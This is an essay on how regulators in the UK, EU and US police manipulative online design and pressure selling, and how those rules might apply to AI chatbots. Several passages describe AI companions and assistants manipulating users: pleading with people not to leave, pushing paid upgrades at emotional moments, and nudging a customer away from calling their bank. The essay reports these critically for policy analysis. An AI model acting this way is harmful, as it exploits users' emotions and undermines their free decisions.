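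The settlement also shows how a regulator can monitor a practice that changes over time. Bristows reports that Emma Sleep must give the CMA data on its timers and high-demand claims from June to November 2026. If Emma Sleep suspects it is breaking its promises, it has five days to fix the problem.

The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, came closer to punishing pressure itself in 2024, when it fined Epic Games €1.125 million over how the company sold items to children in Fortnite. ACM objected to phrases such as "Get it now." These are commands, so they can't be false, but European law bans direct appeals to children to buy, whatever the seller says about the product. ACM also objected to countdown timers because some items stayed on sale after the time ran out. Epic disputed the decision.

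Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers in November 2025. It examined whether the furniture retailer Wayfair made false claims about when its time-limited sales would end, and whether two electrical retailers used defaults to opt customers into extra services. TLT contrasts the speed of the new cases with the Emma Sleep case, which took more than three years.

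### Article 25 and the Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to decide freely. A platform could break this rule by pressuring users without deceiving them, but the first fine involved deception. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X let anyone buy the blue tick that used to mark verified accounts while doing little to check who the buyers were. The rest of the fine concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data.

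Article 25 also has a large gap, because it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. An investment app that sells its own fund would normally fall outside Article 25.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close this gap. The Act would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would keep the Directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

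Article 10 of the proposal would extend the wording of Article 25 to every trader with an online interface. A new blacklist would prohibit certain designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Euronews counted ten entries, including false claims of low stock, as well as pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, neither of which requires a falsehood.

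*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights two smaller changes that could matter for chatbots. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision," so an authority could act against a companion app that pressed people to stay, even if they bought nothing. It also recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. That would suit a recently bereaved user better than a test based on the average consumer. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal gives enough protection where AI agents are involved.

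Another open question is whether a chatbot's replies are part of an "online interface." A cancel button clearly is, but a sentence that the model writes for one user and may never repeat is harder to fit into a rule about how a trader has designed or organised something. The general ban on aggressive practices would still cover the sentence, because that ban applies to any commercial practice.

The proposal would also let the European Commission enforce the rules itself. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal is a regulation mainly because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

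### Article 5 of the AI Act

The ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, but for its first 18 months nobody could enforce it. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) recorded that member states were still designating authorities to enforce it. Most governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices because they had little experience applying it.

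Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The first group would include ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities handle most other systems. If the investment app in the savings example had built its assistant on another company's model, a complaint would normally go to a national authority.

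As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision on manipulation under Article 5. The first publicised enforcement steps concerned other issues. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on September 1 the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described a first test concerning incidents at AI labs. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of decisions is weak evidence about whether the ban can work.

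There are other reasons to expect few cases. A study for the European consumer organisation BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concluded that Article 5 is of limited use against companions, partly because it is unclear how to define the practices the article bans. An authority must also show that a practice caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, which neither CNIL nor the California agency had to do.

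Complaints may not fill the gap, because people can't describe manipulation they haven't noticed. The AI Office accepts reports of suspected breaches through an online form, but PPC Land notes that these must describe the alleged infringement in detail. Most participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment never flagged any manipulation.

Recent changes to Article 5 suggest a more practical way to write such a ban. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider can break the ban without intending the result if its system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is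 lower for small companies.

A similar condition would help with manipulation. An authority could say goodbye to a companion app 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies aimed at keeping the user there. It would not need to find a harmed user or read the company's emails. Someone would still have to decide which replies were manipulative, which is harder than judging whether a picture shows a naked person.

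The AI Act also addresses manipulation outside Article 5. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must address large-scale risks, which the Commission says include harmful manipulation. The AI Office can therefore ask how a company tests its models for manipulation before anyone shows that a conversation broke the law.

### Replika and the American chatbot rules

In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data, gave them inadequate information about it, and had not checked users' ages. It could establish all of this from the privacy policy and the sign-up process, without deciding whether Replika's messages manipulated anyone.

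In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint with the FTC accusing Luka of deceptive marketing and of designing its Replika app to make users emotionally dependent. They also alleged that the app urged people to pay for an upgrade at emotionally charged points in a conversation. A regulator could test this claim about timing by comparing when the offers appeared with what users had just written.

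The FTC has not publicly brought a case on that complaint. In September 2025, it ordered seven other companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

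Families have brought private suits against chatbot companies, and now a state, Florida, has sued OpenAI. Like the FTC, a state that wants to win on manipulation will have to choose between proving that the company misdescribed its product and proving how the chatbot affected users' decisions.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

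These duties are easy to check. Someone can open an account as a 15-year-old, chat for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. But a companion chatbot could give the reminder on time and then beg the user to stay. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement. The legislature removed that provision, which would have been much closer to a rule on manipulation and much harder to enforce.

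### What decided each case

| Case | Practice | Legal ground | Main evidence | Outcome | Falsehood or structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook, France, 2021 | Refusing cookies took longer than accepting | Consent to cookies | Number of clicks | €210 million in fines | Structure |
| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Purchases at one press of a button | Unfairness | Complaints and staff warnings | $245 million settlement | Structure |
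| Epic Games, Netherlands, 2024 | Urging children to buy; timers | Unfair commercial practices | Wording; items still on sale | €1.125 million fine | Both |
| Honda, California, 2025 | Unequal privacy choices | Privacy law | Steps and data required | $632,500 settlement | Structure |
| Replika's maker, Italy, 2025 | Use of personal data | Data protection law | Privacy policy and sign-up | €5 million fine | Neither |
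| Amazon, US, 2025 | Unclear enrolment; slow cancellation | ROSCA and FTC Act | Screens and internal documents | $2.5 billion settlement | Both |
| X, EU, 2025 | Paid "verified" badge | Digital Services Act | Weak identity checks | €120 million fine, partly for the badge | Falsehood |
| Emma Sleep, UK, 2026 | Timers and demand claims | Unfair trading rules | Timers that restarted | Court order and undertakings | Falsehood |

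These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so their proportions mean little. But they show that authorities have won large sums without relying on a lie, which counts against the view that only deception can be proved. The Google, Facebook and Honda cases were about options that took unequal effort to choose, and Epic's American case was about charges that players had not agreed to. No authority in the table won by showing that a real deadline left people too little time. The timeshare judgment of March 2026 condemned pressure to sign on the spot, but the companies had also lied extensively.

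Much of the evidence came from outside the regulators. *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, says that the FTC based its case on design practices that EPIC and consumer organisations had highlighted more than four years earlier. They could identify these practices from screenshots. The researchers Colin Gray, Thomas Mildner and Ritika Gairola later analysed Amazon's "Iliad" process as a sequence and showed how dark patterns on successive screens can reinforce each other, so a reviewer who looked at one page at a time would have missed part of the obstruction.

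The legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos have argued that enforcement concentrates on what regulators can see in an interface and gives too little attention to the systems beneath it. Chatbots make this problem worse. Every customer who cancelled Prime in a given month saw much the same pages, so one set of screenshots could show what they all saw. But two people who try to leave the same companion app may get entirely different replies, and one may face no pressure at all.

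Authorities can still count some things in a conversation, such as the number of messages a customer must send to cancel a subscription through a chatbot. ROSCA already requires a simple cancellation mechanism for subscriptions sold online. A case against a chatbot that makes cancelling difficult is therefore probably the easiest kind of AI manipulation case to win under existing law.

It is harder to build a case on the one friendly sentence that discouraged the phone call in the savings example. An authority would need many similar conversations, or an internal document showing that the company wanted customers to avoid their banks. Such documents helped the FTC a good deal in its case against Amazon. The FTC published a passage in which an Amazon employee called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer."

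### The industry's objections

Companies object that these standards are too vague to show where lawful persuasion ends. A cautious company may then stop using harmless sales techniques, and its customers will miss offers they would have liked.

Amazon's vagueness argument failed in court. The case was a strong test of that objection because Congress had not defined "simple" and the penalty was large. Companies can also learn much from earlier cases. After the French fines, a company that let users accept in one click but made them click four times to refuse could hardly claim to be surprised by a fine. The executives' liability depended on what they had known, which gives some protection to people who make honest mistakes.

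This reply is weaker for chatbots because there are few earlier cases. A developer who read every decision in the table would still not know how many times an assistant may ask whether a user is sure. BEUC's finding about Article 5 supports the industry on this point, although BEUC wants stronger protection. The best answer is probably to publish examples of chatbot replies that a regulator would accept or reject, as California did for banners.

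The objection about lawful persuasion is strongest when the statements are true. In the United States, the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, but the government can restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. That test would make a ban on mentioning real deadlines hard to defend. A rule that kept the savings offer open for a week would be easier to defend because it would regulate the terms of the sale and still let the assistant say anything true about them.

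Trade groups also say that Europe already has enough rules. Peters (2026) makes this case for the Computer & Communications Industry Association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. The association points out that the Commission had recently promised to cut red tape. The argument has some merit, since an aggressive chatbot might already break the 2005 Directive, data protection law and the AI Act. But the Digital Services Act's rule on manipulative design deliberately excludes most ordinary traders, and a company that sells across Europe currently has to deal with 27 national versions of the Directive.

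In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argues by contrast that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. For example, adults would get the right to switch off addictive features, which helps only those who find the setting. She also cites the Commission's forecast that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That definition of harm would cover the minutes that a companion app gains by delaying a user's goodbye.

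AI companies can add that they do not write their models' replies and cannot foresee each one. Emma Sleep's settlement suggests how a regulator could allow for this, since it requires the company to keep records, hand them over and correct problems within days of suspecting them. An AI company could similarly be required to measure how its assistant responds to refusals and fix any problems it finds. It would then face a penalty for ignoring a pattern in its own data rather than for a single reply that nobody had predicted.
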